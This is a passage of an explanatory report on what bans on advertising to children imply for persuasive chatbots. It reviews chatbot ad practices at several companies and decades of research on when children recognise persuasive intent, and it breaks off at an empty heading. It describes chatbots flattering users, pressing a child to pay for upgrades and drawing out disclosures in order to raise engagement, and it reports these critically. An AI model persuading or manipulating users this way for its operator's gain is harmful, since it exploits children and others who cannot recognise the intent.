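# What restrictions on advertising to children imply for persuasive conversational AI

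## What is advertising to children, and how can a chatbot persuade?

Advertising to children is the promotion of goods and services to an audience that many lawmakers consider too young to judge it as adults do. Quebec, Sweden and Norway ban much of it, and other governments restrict it by product, medium or hour of the day, mainly because young children do not understand that advertisements are meant to persuade them. Legislators wrote most of these rules with television in mind. Many children now also talk with chatbots, conversational AI systems that answer typed or spoken messages in fluent language and can keep a conversation going for months. A chatbot can persuade a child without showing anything that looks like an advertisement, and it is not obvious how much of the reasoning behind the existing rules applies to it.

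A toy commercial in a cartoon break lasts perhaps thirty seconds. The cartoon stops, the music changes, and every child watching at that hour sees the same commercial. A nine-year-old, by contrast, might spend some weeks chatting with a cartoon fox in an app before it sends a message one evening saying it would love her to unlock its paid version so they can talk for longer. No break or change in music marks this request. It comes in the same voice the chatbot used to ask about her day, and the system has stored her answers.

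An advertisement usually means a message that someone pays to put before an audience to promote a product, service or brand. By that definition the fox is a doubtful case, because the company behind the app paid nobody to carry its request. The company does have selling intent, which is the aim of getting someone to buy a product. It also has persuasive intent, the wider aim of changing what someone thinks, feels or wants so that they act differently. An anti-smoking campaign, for example, has persuasive intent but no selling intent. A child may understand one of these aims without the other. She can know that the toy company wants her to buy the doll and still not see that the commercial is meant to make her want it.

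Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about when, why and how others try to persuade them. The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the standard account in a 1994 paper, *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, which describes how people build up this knowledge over a lifetime and use it to cope with each new attempt. Noticing a tactic changes its meaning. A shopper may be flattered when a sales assistant compliments a coat on them, but if they then think of sales commission, they see the compliment as a tactic and may trust the assistant less. Friestad and Wright distinguished persuasion knowledge from knowledge of the product and knowledge of the particular seller. A young child has little of all three. Most adults also know little about the seller behind a chatbot, including who runs the system, how the company trained it and what the company earns from the conversation.

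Two more terms describe how the fox differs from the commercial. Embedded advertising is paid promotion placed inside a game, video, story or conversation and not set apart from it, such as a branded car in a racing game. A para-social relationship is a lasting, one-sided sense of knowing and being close to a media figure or character, such as a child may feel for a cartoon dog. A chatbot fits that definition imperfectly because it answers, but the relationship is still one-sided in that a company the child never meets profits from it. A program doesn't have to imitate a person convincingly to start such a relationship. The law scholar Figueroa (2026) retells the story of ELIZA in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, was a simple program that mostly returned open-ended questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a program, but still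 asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

### Four kinds of conversational persuasion

Persuasion by chatbot covers several practices with different paymasters:

1. A labelled advertisement beside or below the chat.
2. A paid recommendation inside a reply.
3. Self-promotion, where the system urges the user to stay, return, pay or disclose more.
4. Persuasion about beliefs or behaviour, with nothing for sale.

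ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, carries labelled advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a sponsored card appears below the answer, a system separate from the chat model picks it, and advertisers cannot alter what the model writes. This is the closest equivalent to a toy commercial, but the choice of advertisement depends on what the user has just typed, which is not possible in broadcasting.

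A paid recommendation in a chatbot's reply is a form of embedded advertising. A child might ask what to give a friend for his birthday and get three ideas, one of which is included because a manufacturer paid. Unless the operator marks the paid idea, it looks exactly like the other two. Google comes close to this in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, where merchants' discounts now "naturally surface" in the response. Companies can also pay for recommendations indirectly. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) describes a growing industry of "generative engine optimization", whose customers pay to have chatbots cite and recommend their brands. A rule about paid placement could miss this practice because the chatbot's operator may receive none of the money.

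The fox is a case of self-promotion. Figueroa calls the business of companion chatbots (systems designed or used as a friend, confidant or partner) "affection as a service", and cites a BBC report of a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. Even without a purchase, an operator that earns from attention or data benefits when its chatbot gets a user to stay ten more minutes or reveal a secret.

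A chatbot can persuade a child without selling anything. It might talk a twelve-year-old into a political opinion or a crash diet, or out of telling her parents something. But parents would welcome much other persuasion that sells nothing. Microsoft, for example, has the older version of its Copilot chatbot encourage young users who bring up mental health or drugs to consult a trusted adult. A flat rule against persuading children would forbid this, along with most teaching, because it is an attempt to change what a child does.

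### Where the persuasion comes from

The simplest source of persuasion in a chatbot is an instruction from the operator, the company that offers it. The operator places text, which users normally do not see, before every conversation. One line of that text is enough to make a character mention the premium plan or praise a sponsor's trainers. This kind of persuasion has an author, and an inspector with access to the text could read the instruction.

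Training can make a chatbot persuasive without leaving a written instruction that anyone could read. Once a language model has learnt to predict text, developers adjust it further. People, or a program that imitates their judgements, score its replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may depend on users' approval or on engagement, such as how long they stay or whether they return the next day. If replies that flatter or end with a question score higher, the model will flatter and ask questions more often, even though nobody decided that it should. It is then hard to say whose intent a child would have to recognise, because the developer was trying to raise a score and the persuasion was a side effect.

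Outsiders mostly do not know how far any large company trains its models this way. An expert whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worried that tying the company's AI assistant to its advertising business gives it more financial reason to keep people chatting. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it is not evidence of what Meta's training rewards. OpenAI writes that it does not optimise for time spent.

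A system that stores earlier conversations can make a request more personal by mentioning a child's exam, or her quarrel with a friend, just before it asks for something. Kopp argues that these systems also store which approach worked on a given user, and then lead with scarcity, social proof or emotional appeal accordingly. OpenAI describes a narrower use of memory, in which past chats and saved memories help to choose which advertisement appears if the user has switched personalisation on.

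The persuasion may also happen outside the conversation. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to select the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. In the company's example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may later see advertisements for hiking boots. These look like ordinary advertisements, and nothing in them shows the connection to the earlier conversation. Meta excludes some topics from advertising, including religion, health, politics and sexual orientation.

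### What the large companies did in late 2026

By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were selling advertising inside conversational products, and Meta was using conversations to target advertising elsewhere. Their rules for minors differ considerably.

OpenAI began testing advertisements on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. It does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, based on the account's age information and, where available, a model that predicts age from signals such as hours of use and the general topics discussed. A teenager wrongly classified as an adult will therefore see advertisements. Anyone who uses ChatGPT without logging in may also see them, because there is no account to exclude, though OpenAI says that advertisements for logged-out users are appropriate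 for all audiences. Kopp adds that the company's original promise, in January 2026, covered only the test period, and that nobody outside the company has audited the age prediction.

Some of OpenAI's other limits apply to users of every age and are more directly relevant to the fox. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), in the version of 20 November, bar advertisements from conversations that show loneliness, grief or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They also allow the company to remove an advertisement that imitates ChatGPT's voice closely enough for users to take it as part of the product. The company evidently accepts that an advertisement next to a confession differs from one next to a recipe. These limits cover advertisers, though, and do not govern what ChatGPT itself may urge a lonely user to do.

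Microsoft, by contrast, shows advertisements to teenagers. The minimum age for Copilot is 13, and Microsoft tells young users of the app version released on 18 August 2026 that they may see advertisements based on what they are asking about in the chat, and on no other information about them. The company describes this as not personalised. A fourteen-year-old who asks about running shoes may get an advertisement for them, and if she has explained at length why she hates her old pair, she has revealed more than a search term would. Leaving out the user's history therefore limits personalisation less in a conversation than on a web page.

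It is less clear whether Meta uses teenagers' conversations with its AI to choose advertisements. Meta's *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023) promised that the company would use only a teenager's age and location to show advertisements, and not their activity on its apps. If that promise covers conversations with Meta AI, a teenager who talks about hiking should not see advertisements for boots as a result. However, the 2025 announcement about AI chats mentions no exception for teenagers. When Fortune raised young people's safety, a spokesperson pointed to the settings that restrict sensitive content, which is a separate issue from advertising. Kopp reads the 2023 rule as still in force, but only for users whom Meta recognises as minors. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that under-18s can still talk to the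 company's general assistant but no longer to its AI characters. This change does not settle whether their conversations with the assistant can be used for advertising.

Google was expanding its chatbot advertising fastest in the autumn. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reported on 29 October that the company was bringing advertisements in AI Mode to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and adding them to follow-up questions in the United States. Google promises to mark them as sponsored. Its separate chatbot app, Gemini, still had no advertisements in June, according to Kopp. On 5 December, Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reported that a job advertisement at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, pointed to a plan for Gemini advertisements based on users' conversations. Kopp found no specific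 disclosure from Google about how it treats teenagers' Gemini chats in relation to advertising.

Kopp's June 2026 survey covers nine companies and lists seven as confirmed or likely to be advertising in chat, using chats to target advertising, or both. Kopp wrote it for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group, and it argues for a ban on all advertising directed at children. Its claims about companies other than the four above are best treated as leads to check. It lists Amazon, whose shopping assistant includes sponsored products and can suggest products by voice on speakers without a screen, which respond to anyone who talks to them, including children. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has tested sponsored links inside its My AI chatbot and sells "AI Sponsored Snaps", in which an advertiser's own chatbot appears among a user's conversations. Elon Musk announced paid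 placements inside the answers of xAI's Grok in August 2025, but Kopp could not confirm that any had appeared. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising, and restricts it to adults.

### How many children use chatbots

Kopp reports that 64% of teenagers in the United States have used an AI chatbot and 30% use one daily. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media, found in 2025 that more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions and that half used them regularly, according to Fortune (2025). Companions are a type of chatbot, so the share of teenagers who have used them should not be higher than the share who have used chatbots. The surveys must have differed in whom they asked or in what they counted as a companion. Kopp adds that only about half of parents know that their teenagers use chatbots.

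Figures for younger children are scarcer but matter more here, because the advertising bans mostly concerned children under 12 or 13. Kopp reports that more than 800,000 children had profiles on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, when the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, acted against the company in 2023. Copilot's minimum age is 13, but some younger children presumably chat on a parent's account or without logging in. A company that recognises minors by their accounts would then take these children for adults or not identify them at all.

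## At what age do children recognise persuasion?

Psychologists' estimates of the age at which children recognise persuasion range from two to over twelve. Much of this disagreement arises because studies differ in what the child had to recognise and how she had to show it. Recognising persuasion can mean telling an advertisement from a programme, understanding that somebody wants her to buy something, understanding that somebody is trying to change what she wants or believes, or expecting the message to be one-sided. With television, children acquire these abilities roughly in that order, some of them years apart.

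### Telling an advertisement from a programme

Researchers usually tested whether children could tell advertisements from programmes by playing them a tape and having them call out, or move a hand, when an advertisement came on. Stutts, Vance and Hudleson (1981) put a commercial for a milk drink into a Bugs Bunny cartoon and asked children to keep a hand on a red square for as long as it lasted. Five- and seven-year-olds could do this, but three-year-olds could not. Levin, Petros and Petrella (1982) cut both programmes and commercials into ten-second extracts, so that children could not identify the commercials by their length. Even the three-year-olds did better than chance, and the five-year-olds were right about 80% of the time. Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) reviewed this work for the American Psychological Association (APA) in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*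 and concluded that children typically begin to tell the two apart at four to five.

But the test requires little understanding. *Child development and interactive marketing* points out that a child may recognise commercials only by surface features such as their jingles, pace and voiceovers. In an experiment by Bijmolt, Claassen and Brus (1998), about 90% of children aged five to eight could identify the advertisements, but only 8% of the five- and six-year-olds could say how they differed from programmes. Young children who try to explain the difference tend to say that commercials are shorter or funnier. Announcements before the commercial break did not generally help, probably because they looked like the programme and often featured its characters. Host selling, where the programme's characters do the advertising, made the task harder even for seven- and eight-year-olds.

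### Selling intent and persuasive intent

*Child development and interactive marketing* describes persuasive intent as part of selling intent, because marketers try to influence people's beliefs in order to sell to them.

Robertson and Rossiter (1974) interviewed 289 American boys in the first, third and fifth grades, asking questions such as what commercials try to get people to do. About half of the six- and seven-year-olds recognised what the researchers called persuasive intent, as did 87% of the eight- and nine-year-olds and 99% of the ten- and eleven-year-olds. However, a boy could be counted as recognising persuasive intent by answering that commercials try to make people buy things, which shows only that he understood selling intent.

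Oates, Blades and Gunter (2002) got much lower figures from British children aged six, eight and ten. They showed the children a cartoon containing three unfamiliar advertisements, each played twice, and the next day asked open questions about what the advertisements were for. *Children's ability to identify search engine advertisements in China and the UK* (Fu, 2019) reports that 25% of the eight-year-olds and 36% of the ten-year-olds could explain persuasive intent. More of the eight-year-olds, 44%, understood that advertisements give people information.

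Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, measured children's understanding of the two aims separately. They showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 children aged 4 to 12 at ten primary schools in Perth, Western Australia, and tested them with pictures and in discussion groups of three or four. By age seven to eight, a majority described selling intent, and by 11 to 12, 90% did. Only 40% of the 11- to 12-year-olds understood persuasive intent. Group discussion is an imperfect test because children can copy one another's answers or keep quiet about what they know, but neither would easily produce a gap of 50 percentage points between the two aims in the same group of children.

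Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2010) questioned children aged 8 to 12 and adults more directly. After each advertisement, they asked whether it was meant to make viewers buy the product (selling intent) and whether it was meant to make them like it (persuasive intent). Understanding of selling intent was growing at about age eight, and understanding of persuasive intent at about ten. At twelve, children still understood both less well than adults did.

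Most children understand selling intent by the age of seven or eight. Children begin to understand persuasive intent between eight and ten, and many still cannot explain it at twelve.

### Expecting bias and tactics

A child who sees that somebody is trying to persuade her may still believe what she hears. Roberts (1982) listed what adults take into account once they recognise a commercial: the source has its own interests, it intends to persuade, persuasive messages are biased, and biased messages need to be read differently. Wilcox and colleagues adopted this list as their standard of mature understanding, but found far less research on the last two points than on intent. Young (2000), in *The Child's Understanding of Promotional Communication*, had already complained that researchers neglected whether children know that advertisements make positive claims about a product.

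The available evidence suggests that children come to recognise persuasion between the ages of eight and twelve. Oates, Blades, Gunter and Don (2003) held group discussions with children aged six to ten. The youngest were the most likely to believe advertisements. The eight-year-olds had begun to doubt them, especially after a product had disappointed them, and the ten-year-olds were sceptical of advertising in general. Ward (1972) found that children over nine often thought advertisements were hiding something. Children generally learn about particular tactics later, at around twelve. A ten-year-old may therefore distrust toy commercials because her last toy broke, but be unable to explain how the commercial made it look sturdy.

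### How the test changes the age

The youngest age in this literature comes from Donohue, Henke and Donohue (1980). They suspected that small children knew more than they could put into words, so they let children aged two to six answer by pointing. After a cereal commercial, each child saw two pictures, one of a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket and one of a child watching television, and pointed to the one that showed what the character in the commercial wanted them to do. About 80% chose the supermarket, and the researchers concluded that very young children understand what commercials are for.

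Ali (2008) criticised this result in *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet*. Only the supermarket picture contained the cereal packet, so a child could succeed by matching it to the packet on the screen. Nobody had checked whether children would have pointed to the supermarket picture anyway because it was livelier. With only two pictures, half of the children who guessed would also be right. According to Ali, when Macklin (1985) offered preschoolers four pictures, 12% chose the shopping scene, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing.

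Ballard-Campbell (1983) ran a fairer version in a rarely cited thesis. All three of his photographs showed the advertised toy: in a shop, on television and in the hands of children playing. A tenth of the four-year-olds, a third of the six-year-olds and four fifths of the eight-year-olds pointed to the shop. When he asked the same children to explain in words what the advertisements were for, the shares were only slightly lower, at under a tenth, a fifth and three quarters. The fairer picture test therefore found little understanding that the children could not put into words.

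In a later experiment, Owen, Auty, Lewis and Berridge (2007) found that only 19% of seven-year-olds showed an awareness of persuasive intent in their spoken answers, but 60% pointed to the picture that represented it, a cartoon of a child shaking his piggy bank to buy the product. However, the children could point to as many of the four pictures as they liked. Ali calculated that they chose about two each, so about half would have picked the piggy bank by chance.

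Ali then ran experiments with the control group that earlier researchers had left out. Children in Britain and Indonesia watched either an advertisement or a programme. They were then asked where it wanted a doll to go, and answered by pointing to one of five doll's house models, including a shop, a kitchen and a garden. The younger children showed no awareness of what the advertisement was for, and understanding appeared only at seven or eight. The question is odd, and some four-year-olds may have failed because they did not understand it. Still, the better-controlled picture tasks point to much the same age as the interviews.

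Even with better pictures, pointing at a shop can show only that a child connects an advertisement with buying, not that she recognises an attempt to change her mind. Several researchers nevertheless described success on these tasks as an understanding of persuasive intent.

Spoken questions can also give misleading results. Ward and Wackman (1973) asked children what a commercial is, and placed fewer than a tenth of the 9- to 12-year-olds at their highest level of understanding. Robertson and Rossiter (1974) passed nearly every boy aged ten or eleven, but they asked what commercials try to get people to do, which implies that commercials try to get people to do something. A yes-or-no question reveals even more of the answer, because a child can pass by agreeing with whatever an adult suggests.

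A child can pass some tests of whether she understands persuasive intent and fail others. Suppose a six-year-old has just watched a commercial in which a cartoon tiger eats cereal. When a researcher asks what an advertisement is for, she says it shows you what they have in the shops. The researcher classifies this answer as information, and she fails. She passes a second test by pointing to a picture of a supermarket, and a third by saying yes when asked whether the people who made the commercial want her to buy the cereal. Some researchers would accept these two results as proof that she understands persuasive intent. But when the researcher asks why they put a tiger in the commercial, she says that it is his favourite breakfast, which fails the test of persuasive intent.

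The exact ages vary with the method, but children recognise selling intent before persuasive intent whenever researchers measure the two separately, and the evidence for understanding at two or three has not held up in better tests. *Children and Advertising* (1999), a sceptical review in a journal on marketing to children, therefore went too far in calling debates about the age of understanding fruitless.

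### Why understanding comes late

For a long time the usual explanation was Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages. Between about two and seven, children judge by appearances and struggle to take another person's point of view. From about seven they can reason logically about concrete things, and from about twelve about abstract ones. These ages fit the advertising findings well. Ward and Wackman also measured children's level of thinking separately from their age, and found that a low level predicted a poor understanding of commercials. Faber, Perloff and Hawkins (1982) found that skill at taking another person's role was the best predictor of understanding persuasive intent. Children who watched a lot of television, and so presumably saw more commercials, understood them no better than others their age, which suggests that exposure alone does not produce the ability.

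The stages are too coarse, however. Ward and Wackman put 53% of five- and six-year-olds at the lowest level, but also 41% of seven- and eight-year-olds, so children do not change abruptly at seven. Preschoolers can also take another person's perspective if the task is simple and concrete enough.

Theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs, wishes and aims, offers a more specific explanation. Persuading someone means trying to influence their mind, so a child who understands little about minds can hardly recognise the intent. According to research cited by Wilcox and colleagues, children develop a coherent understanding of beliefs, desires and motives at six or later. Wilcox and colleagues also describe an experiment in which six-year-olds who had to describe themselves to be picked for a team did not think to make themselves sound good. Researchers later tested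 the link directly in primary-school children and found that those with a more developed theory of mind understood selling intent better, even after allowing for age and language ability.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, but it is a correlation and concerns the easier of the two aims. Theory of mind also cannot explain the whole delay. Children of three to six already try, crudely, to persuade their parents and friends, and a child who understands other people's motives at six may need another four years or more to apply this to a commercial. Part of the reason may be that children know too little about commerce. In a role-play with *Sesame Street* characters, Gentner (1975) found that preschoolers understood buying well before selling, perhaps because they had often been shopping but had never sold anything.

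Executive control is the capacity to direct attention, hold back an impulse and keep an aim in mind. A child might know what advertising is for and still not think of it while watching an advertisement. Roedder (1981) proposed that children between about seven and eleven can use what they know when something prompts them, but seldom recall it unaided until about twelve. If so, tests overstate what children do when watching television at home, because a researcher's question acts as a prompt. But Roedder's evidence came from learning and memory tasks. Fu adds brain imaging in which children showed less activity than adults in a region involved in restraint, but this is evidence of how children respond and only weak evidence of whether they recognise an aim. Of the three explanations for late recognition, executive control has the weakest support.

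### The task force report and later work

In 2004, an American Psychological Association task force concluded that children below seven or eight do not understand the persuasive intent of television advertising. It called advertising aimed at this age group inherently unfair and recommended restricting advertising to children too young to recognise its intent.

Wilcox and colleagues rejected the picture study by Donohue and colleagues because several attempts to replicate it had failed. They also faulted Martin's (1997) meta-analysis of 23 studies for mixing selling intent with persuasive intent. The meta-analysis still found that understanding rose with age, with a moderate correlation of 0.37.

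The report describes children's understanding at eight as rudimentary, since a child of that age may know that a commercial is there to sell and still not expect it to be biased. It leaves open the age at which children's special vulnerability ends, so it does not establish that they can look after themselves from the age of eight. It also acknowledges that too many of the studies measured only whether children understood selling. This suggests that seven to eight is, if anything, too early an estimate of when children recognise persuasive intent.

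Later work supports this. Carter and colleagues found that most 11- to 12-year-olds did not understand persuasive intent, and noted a widespread assumption that children who can describe selling intent have the defences they need. Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, reviewed 38 articles published since 2010 on young people aged 6 to 17, and concluded that critical reasoning about advertising does not appear to be fully developed even in adolescence. They could not combine the results on understanding, or on the effect of age, into an overall estimate. Their review therefore gives good reason to doubt that eight is old enough, but does not establish a different age. Whether understanding protects a child from an advertisement's influence is a separate question.

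### Web pages, games and influencer videos

In 2004 Wilcox and colleagues wrote that psychologists knew virtually nothing about how children recognise advertising on the internet. Blades, Oates and Li (2013), in *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on Web pages*, describe some of the first experiments on the question. The researchers printed web pages containing 27 invented advertisements and asked people to point to any advertisements they saw. Adults found all 27. Six-year-olds found just over a quarter, eight-year-olds about half and ten-year-olds about three quarters. Five-year-olds had recognised television advertisements as well as these ten-year-olds recognised the ones on web pages.

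The page offered fewer clues, with no jingle, voiceover or break in the programme. That seems a more likely explanation than lack of experience with the web, because Indonesian children did about as well as British children of the same age who had used it much more. In a further experiment in China, the researchers asked people why they had pointed where they did. Adults usually gave several reasons, such as the wording or the way the image stood out from the rest of the page. Nearly half the reasons that nine- and eleven-year-olds gave were that they liked the image or had seen it before, even though the researchers had made it up.

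Many of the seven-year-olds in China, and all of the older children, could nevertheless explain what advertising is for. Blades and colleagues count this as understanding persuasive intent, but their definition only requires a child to explain that advertisements try to get people to buy, which is closer to selling intent. With television, children typically recognise advertisements before they understand their purpose, whereas these children understood the purpose and still overlooked advertisements in front of them. Persuasion knowledge is of little use to children when nothing prompts them to apply it.

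Studies of search engines have found similar results. Fu showed made-up pages of search results to Chinese and British children and found that they could not recognise most of the advertisements until the age of 12. In a separate survey of 404 Chinese children aged 5 to 11, few understood that companies pay for some search results.

Advergames, which are games that companies build around their products, separate advertising from other content even less clearly. An (2019) showed 556 South Korean children aged 7 to 11 three images from a game promoting a chain of coffee shops, and those in the second and third grades were less likely to recognise it as advertising than those in the fourth and fifth. The children saw only still images, and would presumably notice less while trying to win the game. Hudders and Cauberghe (2018) showed 180 Belgian children a film clip with product placement for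 a games console, and those aged 10 to 12 identified the commercial content better than those aged 7 to 9. Neither experiment included teenagers, so they cannot show at what age recognition is complete.

There is no well-established age at which children recognise advertising in influencer videos, in which a popular online personality talks to followers and may be paid to feature a product. The presenter may talk about a pair of trainers in the same bedroom and the same tone of voice as she talks about her weekend. Ten-year-olds miss a quarter of the advertisements on a printed web page, and there is little reason to expect them to do better with these videos. Packer and colleagues report that children of all ages have difficulty identifying digital marketing. The advertisements in the web experiments were at least separate images, and some showed a price, which helped the older children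 to spot them. A paid suggestion in a chatbot's reply may have neither of these clues.

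## Does recognising an advertisement protect a child from it?

Most age limits on advertising rest on the assumption that recognising an advertisement protects a child from it. A child who recognises an advertisement and understands its purpose will supposedly question its claims or ignore it, and so want the product less. Researchers call this knowledge a cognitive defence. If the defence works, advertising becomes fair once children have acquired it, and a regulator only has to find the age at which they do. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Nairn, 2009) reports that Coca-Cola and Cadbury also cited cognitive defence when they said that they did not target children under 12.

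For a long time, hardly anyone tested whether recognising an advertisement protects a child from it. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009) pointed out in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* that some researchers measured what children understood about advertising and others measured how it affected them, but few measured both in the same children. They also mentioned a reason to doubt that recognition protects children. Adults know what advertisements are for, and companies still find it worth spending vast sums to advertise to them.

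### Studies of understanding and attitudes

Packer and colleagues looked for evidence on both questions in their review, which mostly covered food advertising. They could pool nine studies that compared the attitudes of young people who had seen an advertisement with those of young people who had seen none or an unrelated one. Advertising improved attitudes to the brand or product by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64), so the average young person who had seen the advertisement liked the brand or product better than about 65% of those who had not. The effect was 0.37 for brands and 0.43 for products.

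Digital and non-digital advertising had almost the same effect, at 0.35 and 0.36. Children understood digital advertising less well, so if understanding protected them, one would expect digital advertising to have influenced them more. The comparison is rough, though, because results varied greatly between studies. When the researchers left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the overall effect remained, but the effect on attitudes to products was no longer significant.

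Seven studies in the review directly tested whether advertising had less effect on the attitudes of children who understood it better. Five found that it did not. In one of the two exceptions, which used pop-up advertisements, children with less persuasion knowledge formed more favourable attitudes. In the other, understanding the advertising reduced its effect only among children who knew that the advertised snack was unhealthy.

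Five of the seven studies found no protection, but some of them could hardly have found any. In the Belgian film-clip experiment by Hudders and Cauberghe, only 1% of the 7- to 9-year-olds and 12% of the 10- to 12-year-olds understood persuasive intent, so very few children had the knowledge that was supposed to protect them. Packer and colleagues rated only one of the seven studies as having a low risk of bias. In that study, 98 Dutch teenagers played a pizza-making game with or without a brand's logo, and recognising the commercial intent made no difference to what they thought of the brand. But the branded game had not improved their opinion of the brand, so there was no effect for recognition to reduce. The seven studies give little support to the idea of a cognitive defence, but they are too weak to rule it out.

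Packer and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They had little evidence on how well teenagers understand advertising, and fewer studies of digital than of non-digital advertising. They relied partly on a machine-learning program to choose what to read, and excluded many articles without looking at their titles. They could not pool the findings on the influence of age, but a supplementary analysis that split the studies at age 12 showed that advertising improved attitudes both in children up to 12 and in teenagers. Advertising therefore works on teenagers, but it is uncertain whether it works as strongly on them as on younger children.

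Livingstone and Helsper (2006) had already argued that teenagers are no harder to persuade than young children. Their review of research on food choice, *Does advertising literacy mediate the effects of advertising on children?*, found no good evidence that advertising influences young children more than teenagers, who know much more about the media. They explained this with a dual-process model, in which people can be persuaded either by surface features, such as a tune or a famous face, or by thinking about the content. Which works better depends on how much the viewer understands. A six-year-old may want a cereal because there is a tiger on the packet, while a fifteen-year-old who understands advertising far better may choose a protein bar because its advertisement makes a plausible case that it builds muscle.

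This explains how teenagers could be as susceptible as small children, but it does not show that they are. A few experiments seem to suggest that teenagers are less susceptible. In a Chilean study that Packer and colleagues include, children watched a film with product placement for McDonald's, and preference for the brand fell steadily with age from 9 to 15. But the older children may have liked McDonald's less before the film, and the study had no group that watched without the placement.

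### Why knowledge goes unused

One possible reason understanding fails to protect children is that advertising can change what they like without their thinking about it. Nairn and Fine (2008) made this argument in *Who's messing with my mind?*, drawing on research in psychology and neuroscience. In an example Nairn gives, a child keeps seeing yoghurt pots with Shrek on them. The pots remind her of the film, and perhaps of going to the cinema with her friends, and she comes to associate the good feelings these memories bring with the yoghurt. Nairn argues that this association forms whether or not the child understands advertising, and even if she distrusts it.

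The supporting experiments mostly involved adults. Gibson (2008), for instance, paired the Coke and Pepsi logos with pleasant or unpleasant words and images, which changed the automatic responses of people who said they had no strong preference between the two. Adults can partly correct for such influence if they stop and think, but they do so less when tired, in a hurry or unaware that anyone is trying to persuade them. When Nairn wrote in 2009, nobody had tested whether children could do the same. She inferred from brain research that teenagers may have less control than ten-year-olds, because puberty makes the brain more responsive to rewards well before self-control has matured. She called for experiments on how the effects differ with age.

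In *Whose minds are messed up?*, Ambler, a marketing scholar at London Business School, questioned whether Nairn and Fine had made a credible case. He read them as suggesting that advertisers deliberately manipulate young children. Nairn and Fine replied in *Not seeing the wood for the imaginary trees* that they had asked when it is fair to advertise to children. They added that people too often treat a child's scepticism as proof that she is a fair target.

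Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues (2011) gave a less radical explanation in *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects*. Advertisements appeal to children's feelings, so children watch them without thinking much and don't recall what they know about advertising. A child who does recall it still has to resist wanting the product. Hoek and colleagues (2020) likewise concluded from their results that this kind of self-control is important in countering the effects of advertising.

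A reminder at the right moment should help children if they simply fail to think of what they know, but it will do much less if their liking forms automatically.

### Warnings and labels

Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016) tested such reminders in *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*. They showed 159 Dutch children aged eight to ten part of a popular television series, followed by a commercial break that included an advertisement for Nutella. Before the commercials, Olec, a cartoon monster from the channel's usual announcements, warned some of the children about commercial intent, saying that commercials are meant to make you like and buy the advertised products. Olec warned others about manipulative intent, saying that commercials "are not always fair, sometimes they tell things that are untrue". Half of the warned children also saw a small picture of Olec waving a red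 flag during the commercials. A control group saw neither a warning nor a flag.

Afterwards the children rated how much they wanted Nutella, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.07 with no warning. It was 2.76 after the warning of commercial intent and 2.60 after the warning of manipulative intent, and the flag made no significant difference to either. With only about 30 children in each group, the differences in desire could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.23). The warning of commercial intent did not significantly raise the children's awareness that the commercial was meant to sell, probably because most of them already knew. The unwarned children scored 3.27 out of 4 on that question.

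The researchers still concluded that the warning of manipulative intent was effective. It raised the children's scepticism from 2.17 to about 2.8, and the more sceptical children wanted Nutella less. Desire was also lower than in the control group when the researchers combined the two groups that had heard this warning. However, the questions about scepticism included whether the commercial was fair and whether it told things that are untrue, which is almost exactly what Olec had just told the children, so some may have repeated the warning. The children who heard it were no more aware of selling or persuasive intent than the others, so if the warning protected them, it did so by making them distrustful.

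A label such as "sponsored" is a milder kind of warning. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how such labels affect older teenagers. They randomly gave 3,149 Taiwanese students aged 15 to 18 one of three versions of a social media post in which somebody brings alcohol-free Heineken to a birthday celebration. The full disclosure opened with a sentence stating that Heineken had sponsored the post, tagged the brand, and ended with hashtags such as #Ad. The partial disclosure had only the hashtags, and the third version had no disclosure.

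| Version of the post | Recognised it as an advertisement | Intention to buy or try the drink (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 65% | 1.96 |
| Partial disclosure | 69% | 2.00 |
| Full disclosure | 80% | 1.99 |

The full disclosure clearly helped students recognise the advertisement and slightly improved their understanding of it. It did not make them more critical of the post or less inclined to buy the drink. However, few students wanted the drink whichever version of the post they saw, so a label could not have reduced their intention to buy it by much.

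Lin and colleagues nevertheless suggest that recognition may protect teenagers, because the students who recognised the advertisement were less inclined to buy, by 0.16 points after adjusting for their other answers. This is only a correlation, and even if recognition caused the difference, the label would have had very little effect. It led an extra 15 students in every hundred to recognise the advertisement, and a drop of 0.16 points among them would lower the group's average by only about 0.02.

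Students who understood the brand's tactics better were more inclined to buy. The questionnaire may partly explain this odd result. One question was whether the brand was trying to influence them by appearing in a context they liked, and students who liked the scene would have been more likely to agree.

### When understanding does help

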